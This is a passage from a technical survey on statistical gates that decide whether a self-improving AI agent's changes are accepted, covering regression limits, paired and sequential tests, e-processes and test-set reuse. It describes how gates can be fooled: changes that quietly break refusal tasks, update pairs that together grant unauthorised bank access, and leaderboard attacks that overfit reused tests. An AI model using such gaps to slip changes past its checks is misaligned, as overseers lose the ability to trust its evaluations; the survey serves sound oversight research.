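If every accepted change raises a single combined score, that score never falls, but the system can still lose abilities. An agent that solves 700 of 1,000 tasks might adopt a change that lets it solve 60 of the 300 tasks it had failed but makes it fail 40 that it had solved. Users who relied on those 40 tasks are worse off, and a gate based only on the total would not detect the loss, because the total rises to 720.

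Cai and colleagues propose a condition that looks at the two groups separately. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. The gain on failed tasks, L, is the average improvement on those tasks multiplied by Z, so it measures how much they add to the overall score. Let δ be the largest average change, up or down, that the gate allows on tasks that used to succeed. In the worst case that whole change is a loss, which lowers the overall score by (1 − Z)δ. The candidate is therefore sure to improve the overall score if

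L > (1 − Z)δ.

With a failure rate of 30% and an allowed change of 0.05, the gain must exceed 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Because L already includes the failure rate, the average improvement on the failed tasks must exceed 0.035 / 0.3, or about 0.117. In the example with 1,000 tasks, a change must solve at least 36 of the 300 that used to fail.

The change that solved 60 tasks and broke 40 easily passes this part, since its L is 0.06. It fails the limit on the other group because 40 out of 700 is 0.057, just over 0.05. If it had broken 30 tasks instead, the average change in that group would have been 0.043, and the gate would have accepted it. The condition would then have guaranteed an overall gain of at least 0.025, and the true gain would have been 0.03.

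A gate can only estimate these quantities, so Cai and colleagues add an allowance for error to each. If L, Z and the average change could each be off by 0.01, the estimated gain has to exceed 0.01 + 0.71 × 0.06, or about 0.053. The change then has to solve 53 of the failed tasks instead of 36.

The definitions also use each task's expected score over repeated runs, because agents often give different results on the same task. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks. It will fail about 300 on one run. On a second run, it will solve about 210 of those 300 and fail about 210 of the other 700. A tester who grouped the tasks by whether the agent solved them on the first run, then compared the two runs, would find a large gain in one group and a large loss in the other, even though the agent had not changed. The groups also change after every accepted candidate, so the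 tester has to measure the new incumbent afresh.

Limiting the change in both directions treats unexpected improvements on previously successful tasks as possible losses, and may reject a candidate for being too much better. Cai and colleagues also give a rule that measures losses directly, which becomes important when the system is near its performance ceiling.

If the allowances for error hold throughout the run, the guaranteed gains from accepted changes add up, so the average score cannot decline by bio-creep. Particular abilities still can. Of the 700 tasks that the agent used to solve, 30 might involve refusing unauthorised requests. A change that broke all 30 and left the other 670 unaffected would have an average change of 0.043, which is within the limit, and could pass if it solved enough of the tasks that the agent used to fail. The next change could then break another small group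 of tasks.

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring performance separately for each subgroup that matters. The designer could then set a separate margin for refusals, but the gate would need enough refusal tasks to test it. With only 30, it can detect only a large loss.

### Changes that are harmful only together

Two changes can each be harmless alone but cause harm together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose rules let one group of people use any bank account whose details are in its memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another stores the details of a bank account in the agent's memory. Bob can get into the account after both updates but not after either one alone, because he needs the permission from the first and the account details from the second.

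To find such cases, Zhang, Liu and colleagues used existing self-improvement methods, with no attacker involved, to produce updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. For each pair of updates to different components, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept only the pairs in which the original agent was safe and each update alone preserved both safety and task performance. They counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates in place and the record of its actions showed that the combination was responsible.

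They also tested sets of three updates in all eight configurations, and counted a failure of the full set only if the seven smaller configurations were all acceptable. The benchmarks are sets of simulated tasks with explicit safety rules.

| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | not tested |
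| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The rates differ about twelvefold between benchmarks, largely because of how the researchers chose tasks and paired updates, and the study does not estimate how common such failures are in practice. Even a low rate could matter over a long series of changes, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of changes. Twenty accepted changes form 190 pairs. If 1.5% of those pairs were unsafe, the system would contain about three unsafe pairs.

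A gate that tests changes one after another also tests their combinations, because each candidate includes every change accepted before it. It misses a combination if developers test two changes separately against the same incumbent and then merge both, or if no test task exercises both changes. In the banking example, the gate would need a task in which Bob asks for the account.

This second weakness appeared in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation of SHE, a method that retests the whole harness for safety and performance after an update. With SHE, 6 of the 22 unsafe pairs on AgentDojo still led to a violation. Checking every action as the agent worked left 1 such pair. Their own monitor predicts which changes might interact and checks actions that involve those combinations. It left 2 while checking about a third of the actions.

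Testing all combinations in advance quickly becomes impractical. With ten stored items in each of three components, there are 1,300 ways to combine items from two or three different components, and adding one more item creates another 120. Comparing the candidate with more earlier versions would not help either. None of them has the fault, so detecting it depends on whether the test set includes a task that triggers it, not on how many versions are compared.

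### Rules for updates to medical software

Medical regulators have had to decide how much freedom to give a manufacturer whose product keeps changing. The current US policy is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A manufacturer applying to market an AI-enabled device can include a change control plan, which describes the modifications it intends to make and how it will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each one. The guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

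The guidance sets no enforceable limit on the errors that accumulate over a series of updates. It only makes recommendations, and the law firm Knobbe Martens notes that, according to the FDA, such documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. None of the plan's three parts is a limit on accumulated error, but a manufacturer could write one into its validation methods, for instance by requiring every update to stay within a fixed margin of the version the FDA first reviewed.

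The plan does restrict the kind of change, because the FDA sees the list of modifications before any of them happens. This suits a manufacturer who expects to retrain a model on new scans every few months. Such a list would be much harder to write for a system that invents its own modifications.

*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026) describes how China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, treats a model that its manufacturer has retrained on new data. The regulator's guideline compares the model's performance with that of the last registered version. A statistically significant difference makes the update a major change, which needs a new submission. Otherwise the manufacturer can handle the update through its own quality management system. Because small updates do not change the reference version, a series of them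 cannot drift far without producing a detectable difference, provided the tests are large enough.

But this rule puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Suppose the registered version detects 90% of cases and an update detects only 85%. If the manufacturer tests each version on a separate group of 100 ill patients, the difference will be statistically significant only about one time in five, and the update will count as minor the other four times.

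## Testing one candidate

A rule like China's, which accepts an update unless a test detects a change, is especially likely to miss rare failures. Suppose a candidate deletes a user's files in 1% of its tasks, and a gate accepts any candidate that does nothing harmful in 100 trials. The chance that all 100 trials are harmless is 0.99^100, so the gate accepts this candidate 37% of the time. The designer would not know that figure, because it depends on a failure rate nobody has measured.

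A gate that treats a candidate as harmful until the evidence shows otherwise has a known error rate. The designer first decides what failure rate would be intolerable and how often the gate may accept a candidate that bad, then works out how much evidence that requires.

### How many clean trials are enough

A candidate that fails with probability p in each independent trial gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep this at or below the level α, the gate needs

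n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p), or roughly ln(1/α) / p.

When α is 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so after n clean trials the designer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug safety specialists use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. By this rule, 100 clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

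Showing at the 5% level that a candidate fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a more general formula that also works for other levels, which a gate may well need. If a designer expects 10,000 attempts and divides a 5% error budget equally among them, the level α for each is 0.000005, and the number of clean trials rises to about 12,200. This level is 10,000 times stricter but takes only about four times as many trials, because the number grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Lowering the limit on the failure rate raises the number much faster, since a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

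Long tests also reject good candidates. A candidate that fails once in 10,000 trials is ten times better than the limit, but it has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and a 30% chance of completing 12,200. If the designer instead runs about 4,750 trials and allows one failure, the level stays at 5% and the good candidate passes 92% of the time.

The designer has to choose that rule before the trials start. Suppose a tester plans on 3,000 clean trials, sees one failure, and only then extends the test to 4,750. A candidate can now pass with no failures in 3,000 trials or one in 4,750. For a candidate that fails on average once in 1,000 trials, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

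These figures are valid only if the trials resemble real use and somebody would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For an AI agent, 3,000 clean runs show nothing about deleted files if nobody checked the files. The trials must also be independent, and running the same 30 tasks 100 times each does not produce 3,000 independent trials.

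### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

The rule of three suits failures so rare that a good candidate will probably show none. On ordinary accuracy, both versions fail often, so the gate has to compare their failure rates. This comparison needs far fewer tasks if both versions take the same ones. Suppose each version solves about 70% of its tasks, and their results differ on 10% of shared tasks. With a separate set for each version, the gate would need about four times as many tasks per version to measure the difference equally well, because one version might get an easier set.

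Tasks on which the two versions give the same answer contain no information about which is better. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, bases a test called DISCERN on this fact. Let A be 1 if the two versions give different answers to an input and 0 otherwise, and let D be the candidate's error on that input minus the incumbent's, with errors scored as 0 or 1. D is zero whenever A is zero, so the candidate's average loss of accuracy is

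Δ = E[D] = E[D × A],

and Δ cannot be larger than the share of inputs on which the answers differ. If two classifiers disagree on fewer than 1% of inputs, their accuracy differs by less than 1 percentage point, and a tester can establish this without knowing a single correct answer.

When the versions disagree more often, people have to supply correct answers, but only for the inputs they disagree on. Balachandran replayed thousands of tests on real pairs of models. DISCERN cleared 56% of the harmless updates without any correct answers. When it needed correct answers, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for a method that had people label every sampled input.

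DISCERN declares a candidate safe when there is evidence that Δ is below a chosen tolerance, and declares a regression when there is evidence that Δ is above zero. With too little data it declares neither, so a designer can keep the burden of proof on the candidate by leaving the incumbent in place until DISCERN declares the candidate safe.

The method saves the most where human labelling is the main expense. A coding agent's tasks are usually marked automatically, and the main expense is running the agent. Both versions must still run on every task to find those where their answers differ. The method also assumes that identical answers get identical scores, and Balachandran does not extend the guarantee to open-ended text graded by a judge.

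Small test sets produce few disputed tasks. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that an exact paired test at the 5% level needs at least six disputed tasks, all won by the same version. With 60 tasks, it therefore cannot detect a difference below 10 percentage points. That minimum applies to a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. A gate that tests only for improvement can accept a new version that wins five out of five disputed tasks, because a fair coin gives five heads in a row only 3.1% of the time. Five tasks out of 60 is still a gain of about 8 percentage points.

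Much larger test sets can also be too small to compare models that perform similarly. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. For 11 pairs, the benchmark had too few questions for a test with a 5% significance level and 80% power.

### Why repeated looks increase the error

Every test task costs money, so a tester will want to check the tally as it grows and stop once the result is significant. But each check adds another chance that a lucky streak will make the result significant and end the test, even if more data would have cancelled the streak out.

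The table gives the chance of at least one significant result when researchers compare two equally good treatments in a clinical trial, testing at the 5% level at equally spaced points. The figures are from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* puts the chance of a false positive at 100% when there is no limit on the number of looks at the data. These tests are two-sided, so they count errors in both directions, while a gate acts only on errors that favour the candidate. Those are about half of the total, but they increase just as steeply with the number of looks.

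A gate can validly use a test with a fixed sample size if it chooses the number of tasks in advance and withholds the tally until all of them have run. Wu and colleagues did this with their image classifier, using 25,000 draws for each test. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, therefore goes too far in concluding that such tests are "invalid by construction" for a self-evolving agent because the agent inspects its own statistics every round. However, the gate must run all 25,000 draws even if the first thousand would have been enough to decide. If the test fails, the gate also cannot simply add more data and try again.

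### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a test that lets the tester check the results after every observation. It compares two exact hypotheses. For a gate, one might be that the candidate wins each disputed task with probability 0.5, which would make it no better than the incumbent, and the other that it wins each with probability 0.75.

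After each disputed task, the tester updates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the second hypothesis explains the results so far than the first. The ratio starts at 1. Each win multiplies it by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, because a win is 1.5 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and each loss multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

The test has two thresholds. If α is the allowed chance of a false acceptance and β the allowed chance of missing the improvement, the gate

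- accepts when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α,
- rejects when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and
- otherwise runs another task.

With α = 5% and β = 20%, the thresholds are 16 and about 0.21. The test accepts the candidate after seven straight wins and rejects it after three straight losses. The error rates are approximate because the ratio usually overshoots a threshold. An upper threshold of 1/α, here 20, guarantees a false acceptance rate of at most 5%.

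A test with a fixed sample needs 23 disputed tasks to achieve the same two error rates. Wald's test takes about 17 on average if the candidate really wins 75% of them, and about 11 if it is no better than the incumbent. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equally low error rates can need fewer tasks on average under either hypothesis.

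Wald's test is optimal in the average number of tasks it needs, so a particular test may well run past 23. The theorem also covers only the two stated win rates, and a designer rarely knows in advance how good an improvement will be. If the candidate actually wins 60% of disputed tasks, Wald's test may not be the quickest.

### Testing by betting

Wald also showed that, when the first hypothesis is true, the probability that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however many observations are made. An e-process extends this idea to tests that don't need an exact second hypothesis. It is easiest to understand as a series of bets.

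A gambler starts with wealth E = 1. Before each disputed task, the gambler bets a fraction λ of their current wealth on the candidate at even odds. Wealth becomes E × (1 + λ) if the candidate wins and E × (1 − λ) if it loses. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins at most half of the disputed tasks on average. Each bet is then fair or unfavourable, so no choice of bet sizes or stopping time can raise the gambler's expected wealth above 1.

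Now suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, expected wealth would be more than 20 × 5% = 1, which is impossible. The general result, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, is that when the candidate is no better,

P(E reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α.

The error bound covers all checks together, so checking the tally more often does not increase the error. The gate can accept the change as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, and the tester can end the test without accepting at any point before then.

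ZayxShawn's PACE uses this rule with λ = 0.5 and α = 5%, so it stakes half of the current wealth on each disputed task and accepts the candidate when wealth reaches 20. A win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it, as in the example of Wald's test, so PACE is the same test without a lower threshold. The table compares the number of wins PACE needs with the number needed by an exact test run once, at a sample size fixed in advance.

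| Losses | PACE, level 5% | One look, level 5% | PACE, level 0.05% | One look, level 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 wins | 5 wins | 19 wins | 11 wins |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 23 | 17 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 | 24 | 19 |

Eight straight wins raise wealth to 25.6, and eleven wins with two losses raise it to 21.6. At a level of 0.05%, which a designer might use to spread a 5% budget over 100 attempts, wealth has to reach 2,000, which takes nineteen straight wins. Requiring the extra wins makes it possible to stop at any time. A gambler who staked everything would reach 20 after five straight wins, but a single loss would leave nothing to bet with.

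Staking half also has a serious weakness, because over a long test wealth grows only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of disputed tasks. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but the gambler's wealth tends to shrink, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is below one half even with unlimited tasks. ZayxShawn says that small gains need more evidence and that the gate may run out of tasks first. When staking half, more tasks would not solve the problem for gains this small. With a 20% stake, wealth would reach 20 after roughly 150 disputed tasks on average.

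Wu and colleagues don't have to guess the right stake, because their e-process divides the initial wealth equally among four gamblers, who stake 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of their wealth on each bet. The e-process then adds up the gamblers' wealth. The total obeys Ville's inequality because the division is fixed before the first bet. Eight straight wins are again enough to accept a candidate at the 5% level, and with enough tasks the gamblers with smaller stakes will also detect a candidate that wins 60% of them. A tester who ran the four bets separately and used whichever did best would lose the guarantee.

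### How PACE performed

ZayxShawn's June 2026 experiments used school mathematics problems and three Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In each round, a separate model proposed one edit to their instructions. The gate used the same 40 questions throughout, which weakens the guarantee because earlier results can influence later candidates. ZayxShawn then audited the decisions on 120 questions that the gate never used. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on these questions did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

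In the first setting, described earlier, removing a deliberately harmful line from the instructions gives a large gain. The table shows averages over five runs and the standard deviation of the final gain.

| Model | Gate | Accepted per run | False | Harmful | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 ± 3 |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 ± 4 |
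| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 ± 30 |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 ± 4 |

In every run, PACE accepted the removal of the harmful line and no other change. Because it could stop early, it scored fewer questions than the greedy gate on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,712 against 2,080. ZayxShawn left the smallest model out of this setting because it could not do the mathematics even without the harmful line.

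These results are good evidence against the greedy gate, but weaker evidence for PACE in particular. A paired test with a fixed sample size accepted exactly the same changes. ZayxShawn argues that PACE performs better when the level or the number of questions varies, but the table for that experiment compares it only with the greedy gate. The sample is also small. None of PACE's ten acceptances in this setting was false, but even if 26% of its acceptances were false in the long run, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false ones in ten.

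The improvement was also unusually easy to find. PACE needs at least eight wins, so if it uses each of 40 questions once, it can accept only a candidate that gains at least 20 percentage points on them. ZayxShawn tried a milder harmful line on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the available gain was about 18 points. PACE gained 14 points on average, with no false acceptances. The greedy gate gained the full 18, but 17% of its acceptances were harmful. A designer who could easily undo a bad change might reasonably prefer the greedy gate in that case.

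The second setting offered no large improvement, and the models' answers varied randomly between attempts. ZayxShawn ran each model three times.

| Model | Greedy: accepted per run | Greedy: false | PACE: accepted per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |

PACE accepted one change in three runs on each of the two smaller models, and apparently neither was a real gain. ZayxShawn does not report how many acceptances were harmful in this setting. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under the greedy gate, while PACE left all three models within about a point of their starting scores. Experiments on another set of arithmetic problems and on science questions had similar results, again with three runs each.

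ZayxShawn describes the guarantee as "per-decision", so it does not cap the chance of an error somewhere in the run.

### When the improvements are small

In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built their own version of PACE and tested it on a much harder task. Using published benchmark scores for language models, they treated one model as the incumbent and the ten models closest to it in accuracy as candidates. A candidate qualified if it was at least 2 points better on one group of tasks and no more than 2 points worse on another. The gate had to find a candidate that qualified or establish that none did.

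The PACE-style gate made no wrong decisions in 384 runs, but it reached a decision in only 4% of them. The conditions were severe because the researchers divided a 5% level among ten candidates and two groups of tasks, leaving 0.25% for each comparison. Still, a system that has used up its easy improvements would often face differences of the size tested here.

Wang and colleagues' own method, BranchCert, decided all 384 runs after reading about 38% of the scores, and was wrong in 2 of them. Much of its advantage comes from solving an easier problem, which is to determine which candidates did better on one fixed set of tasks. Reading every score would answer that with certainty. PACE tests whether the candidate is better on the wider range of tasks from which the test questions came, which would remain somewhat uncertain even after reading every score.

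The researchers also tested the common shortcut of accepting the first candidate that beats the incumbent on a handful of tasks. They adapted the rule from GEPA, a program that improves prompts, and applied it to recorded rounds in which a model had rewritten its own instructions. With three tasks, the rule accepted a candidate that did not qualify in 57.8% of runs. With 30 tasks, it did so in 77.1%. The larger sample probably did worse because the rule accepts any lead, however small. Similar versions usually tie on three tasks, but on 30 tasks one of the eight candidates can easily get ahead by luck.

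Stopping early can also leave more of the evaluation budget for finding improvements. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave two self-improvement loops the same evaluation budget. The loop that scored every candidate on every task completed four rounds, and the loop that used a version of BranchCert completed twelve. Over three runs, the first loop raised accuracy on mathematics problems by an average of 5.3 points and the second by 11.2, although they finished almost level in one run.

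## Using the same test data again

Both of those loops tested every round's candidates on the same tasks. Most self-improving systems do this, because good test tasks are expensive to write and mark. Reusing tasks can make a system look better than it is, because the highest score in a round is probably partly due to luck, and because a proposer that sees the scores can write later candidates to suit those tasks.

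### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose a system writes 100 candidates, each of which would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and a tester scores them all on the same 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. If the candidates' errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard errors too high. The top candidate therefore scores about 73.6%, and its apparent gain of 3.6 points is due entirely to chance.

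The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.2 points for 10 candidates to 4.7 points for 1,000. Using a small test set increases it more. The best of 100 equally good candidates would score about 17 points too high on a test of 40 questions, the number ZayxShawn used.

Real candidates tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the bias. If each pair of the 100 candidates gets different results on 10% of the 1,000 questions, the winner's score is only about 1.8 points too high.

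If the developer fixes the list of candidates before seeing any results, a union bound covers this kind of luck. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard version for k candidates and n test questions:

P(any score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n).

With 100 candidates and 1,000 questions, all the scores are within 6.4 points of their true values with 95% confidence. With 10,000 candidates, they are within 8 points.

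### How feedback makes the bias worse

The formula fails when earlier scores influence later candidates. Blum and Hardt showed how badly with an attack on the public leaderboard of a machine learning competition. The organisers hold a list of hidden answers, each 0 or 1, and tell participants how many they got right. The attacker, who knows nothing about the subject,

1. submits k lists of random guesses,
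2. keeps the lists that scored at least 50%, and
3. submits a final list that gives, for each question, the most common answer among the lists kept.

With 4,000 hidden answers, a list that survives step 2 is right about 50.6% of the time on average. A majority vote combines these small advantages into a final list, which scores about 58% after 500 random lists, although its accuracy on new questions is still 50%. The best of the 500 would score only about 52.4%. After 4,000 lists, the attack reaches about 71%, and the best single list about 53%.

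In general, the attack inflates the score by an amount of order √(k/n), while the error for a fixed set of candidates is of order √(log k / n). The attacker could not have included the final list in such a set beforehand, because it depends on which random lists scored well. Rounding the scores does little to prevent the attack, since the attacker only needs to know which lists reached 50%.

Ordinary data analysis can have the same effect without any intent to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 variables, none of them related to the labels. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over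 63% on the test set, but its true accuracy was 50%. An agent that tries many small edits, keeps those that seemed to help and combines them follows much the same procedure.

### Fresh data, or less feedback

Testing each candidate on new questions removes the problem, and the guarantees of all the tests described earlier still hold. But 500 attempts with 1,000 questions each require 500,000 questions, and ZayxShawn points out that an agent rarely has that many. The alternatives keep one test set and limit what the proposer can learn from it.

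Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only when a submission beats the best published score by more than a chosen step, and otherwise repeats the old score. This defeats the attack because new records soon become rare. Even without a minimum step, only about seven of 500 lists of random guesses would set a record, so the attacker has about seven useful lists to combine instead of 250.

With a suitable step, the Ladder reports the best true score so far with an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of answers in the test set. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, thousands of submissions add little error. The guarantee is weak for small test sets, though. With 4,000 answers and 500 submissions, the explicit bound only guarantees that the published score is within about 22 points of the best true score so far, at 95% confidence.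 With a million answers, the bound is about 3.5 points.

The method performed much better than that in practice. Blum and Hardt built a version without a fixed step, which publishes a score when it beats the record by one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Under attack with 4,000 answers, its error was no larger than expected from picking the best of k random lists. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. However, one standard error corresponds to a test at roughly the 15% level, so this version keeps leaderboard scores accurate but is too lenient to serve as a gate.

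The protection also weakens if one participant has several accounts. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to a self-modifying system that explores several branches at once and keeps a separate record for each.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout algorithm, Thresholdout, can score every candidate. The developer can use the training set freely, but only the algorithm can access the holdout set. For each candidate, the algorithm compares the average scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from an overfitting budget. It stops returning scores when the budget reaches zero. Noise in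 both the threshold and the returned score makes the output depend very little on any single holdout example, so a proposer cannot learn enough about individual examples to exploit them.

To keep all m answers within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, given an overfitting budget of b, Thresholdout needs a holdout set of order

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{b, √(b × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

This expression leaves out very large constants. For 1,000 candidates, an error of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the theorem's settings require about 70 million examples. Dwork and colleagues say these settings are not meant for direct use. In the experiment with random labels, they used looser settings that the proof does not cover, and 10,000 holdout examples were enough to prevent overfitting.

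The table compares how the errors shrink as the test set grows. The randomised Ladder is from Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*.

| Method | Size of the error | Data needed to halve it, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 4 times as much |
| Every score revealed, under attack | at least √(k/n) | 4 times |
| Ladder | (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) | 8 times |
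| Randomised Ladder | 1/n^0.4 | 5.7 times |
| Thresholdout, fixed overfitting budget | 1/√n | 4 times |

Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log k / n), even for candidates fixed in advance.

### Revealing only pass or fail

The proposer will usually know whether the system adopted its change, so a gate has to reveal at least that much. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) shows how to reuse test data safely when the developer learns only whether each change was adopted.

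The developer's first candidate cannot depend on the test data. The second depends on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second candidates, four possible third ones, and so on. Over T attempts, the possible candidates form a tree of size 2^T − 1. The developer follows only one path through the tree, but their way of working determines all of it before any testing. An ordinary test is therefore valid for each candidate on the tree, and a union bound over all of them covers whichever path the developer takes.

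With 15 attempts, the tree has 32,767 candidates. Dividing a 10% error budget equally among them leaves each a significance level of about 0.000003, which few improvements can meet. Feng and colleagues recover some power by passing a successful candidate's share of the budget to the candidates that follow it. They gain more by accounting for the similarity between successive versions, whose test results tend to rise and fall together. In their most powerful method, the developer also writes down an update plan in advance, and the test gains power the more closely the actual updates follow it.

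In one simulation, a developer retrained a model on a growing stream of data and could test up to 15 updates on the same 800 examples. Most of the updates were real improvements.

| Method | Updates approved, on average |
|---|---|
| Equal split over the tree | 2 |
| Passing on unused budget | 4.5 |
| Also allowing for similarity between versions | 5 |
| Also using a plan written in advance | 5.5 |

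The final models had an average AUC of 0.80 under the last method and 0.75 under the first. (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.)

Pass-or-fail feedback gives little protection without such a correction. In another simulation, a developer tried to overfit to 100 test examples over 50 attempts, starting from a model that no change could improve. A gate that tested each change at the 10% level approved at least one harmful change in 75% of runs. By the end, it had certified a gain of at least 0.02 in AUC, while the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. Some of this comes from the usual accumulation of errors over 50 tests. Feng and colleagues' methods kept the chance of approving any harmful change to 10%.

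Counting the tree also shows how large a reused test set must be. Suppose a designer expects 500 attempts, has a 5% error budget for the run, and would need 1,000 fresh questions per attempt to detect a certain gain 80% of the time. The table gives rough requirements for detecting the same gain at the same rate.

| Approach | Questions to write | Questions each candidate must answer |
|---|---|---|
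| Fresh questions each time | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| One set, any number of acceptances | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| One set, stop after 5 acceptances | 3,200 | 3,200 |

Reusing test data means writing fewer questions, but each candidate has to do more work. For a coding agent, whose tasks are often cheap to mark but expensive to run, the method in the middle row may cost more than using fresh data. The method in the last row is much better because acceptances reveal the information. There are 2^500 possible sequences of 500 passes and fails, but only about 258 billion of them have at most five passes.

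Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, use this fact in a gate called REUSE, which tests several candidates per round and becomes stricter with each acceptance. If there are J candidates per round and p earlier acceptances, the level for each candidate in round t is the error budget B divided by

t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × J^(p+1),

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds had an acceptance. With probability at least 1 − B, every change accepted during the run is then a real improvement, provided that the proposer learns nothing else about the test set.

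The significance level soon becomes tiny. With a 5% error budget and eight candidates per round, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in round 100 after three acceptances. If two versions get different results on 1,000 of 10,000 tasks, the candidate must then lead by about 2.5 percentage points to pass, compared with about half a point at the ordinary 5% level.

Another approach is to raise the standard of evidence on reused tasks by a fixed amount, as Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) do in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. This works only if reuse inflates the scores by no more than the designer assumed.

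### How much overfitting occurs in practice

Machine learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, with better results than theory suggests. The best-known evidence comes from two 2019 studies. In one, researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped on the new sets, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over. The other study found little overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions.

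In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether this also holds for AI agents. They had Claude Opus agents improve models on eight datasets, including image classification and language modelling. The agents saw only the validation score of each model they submitted, not the validation examples. Over runs of up to several hundred iterations, validation scores stayed close to scores on a holdout set that the agents never used. Other agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did as well or slightly better on the holdout set.

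Sun and colleagues measured the size of the bias and the number of false acceptances. In their experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used the same evaluation examples throughout. They then tested every accepted change on 50,000 other examples and counted it as a false acceptance if accuracy did not rise. The table shows results with 2,000 evaluation examples. The last column shows how much the reused examples overstated the total gain.

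| Rule | Accepted per run | False, in 30 runs | True gain (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if it beats the incumbent | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Paired test at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
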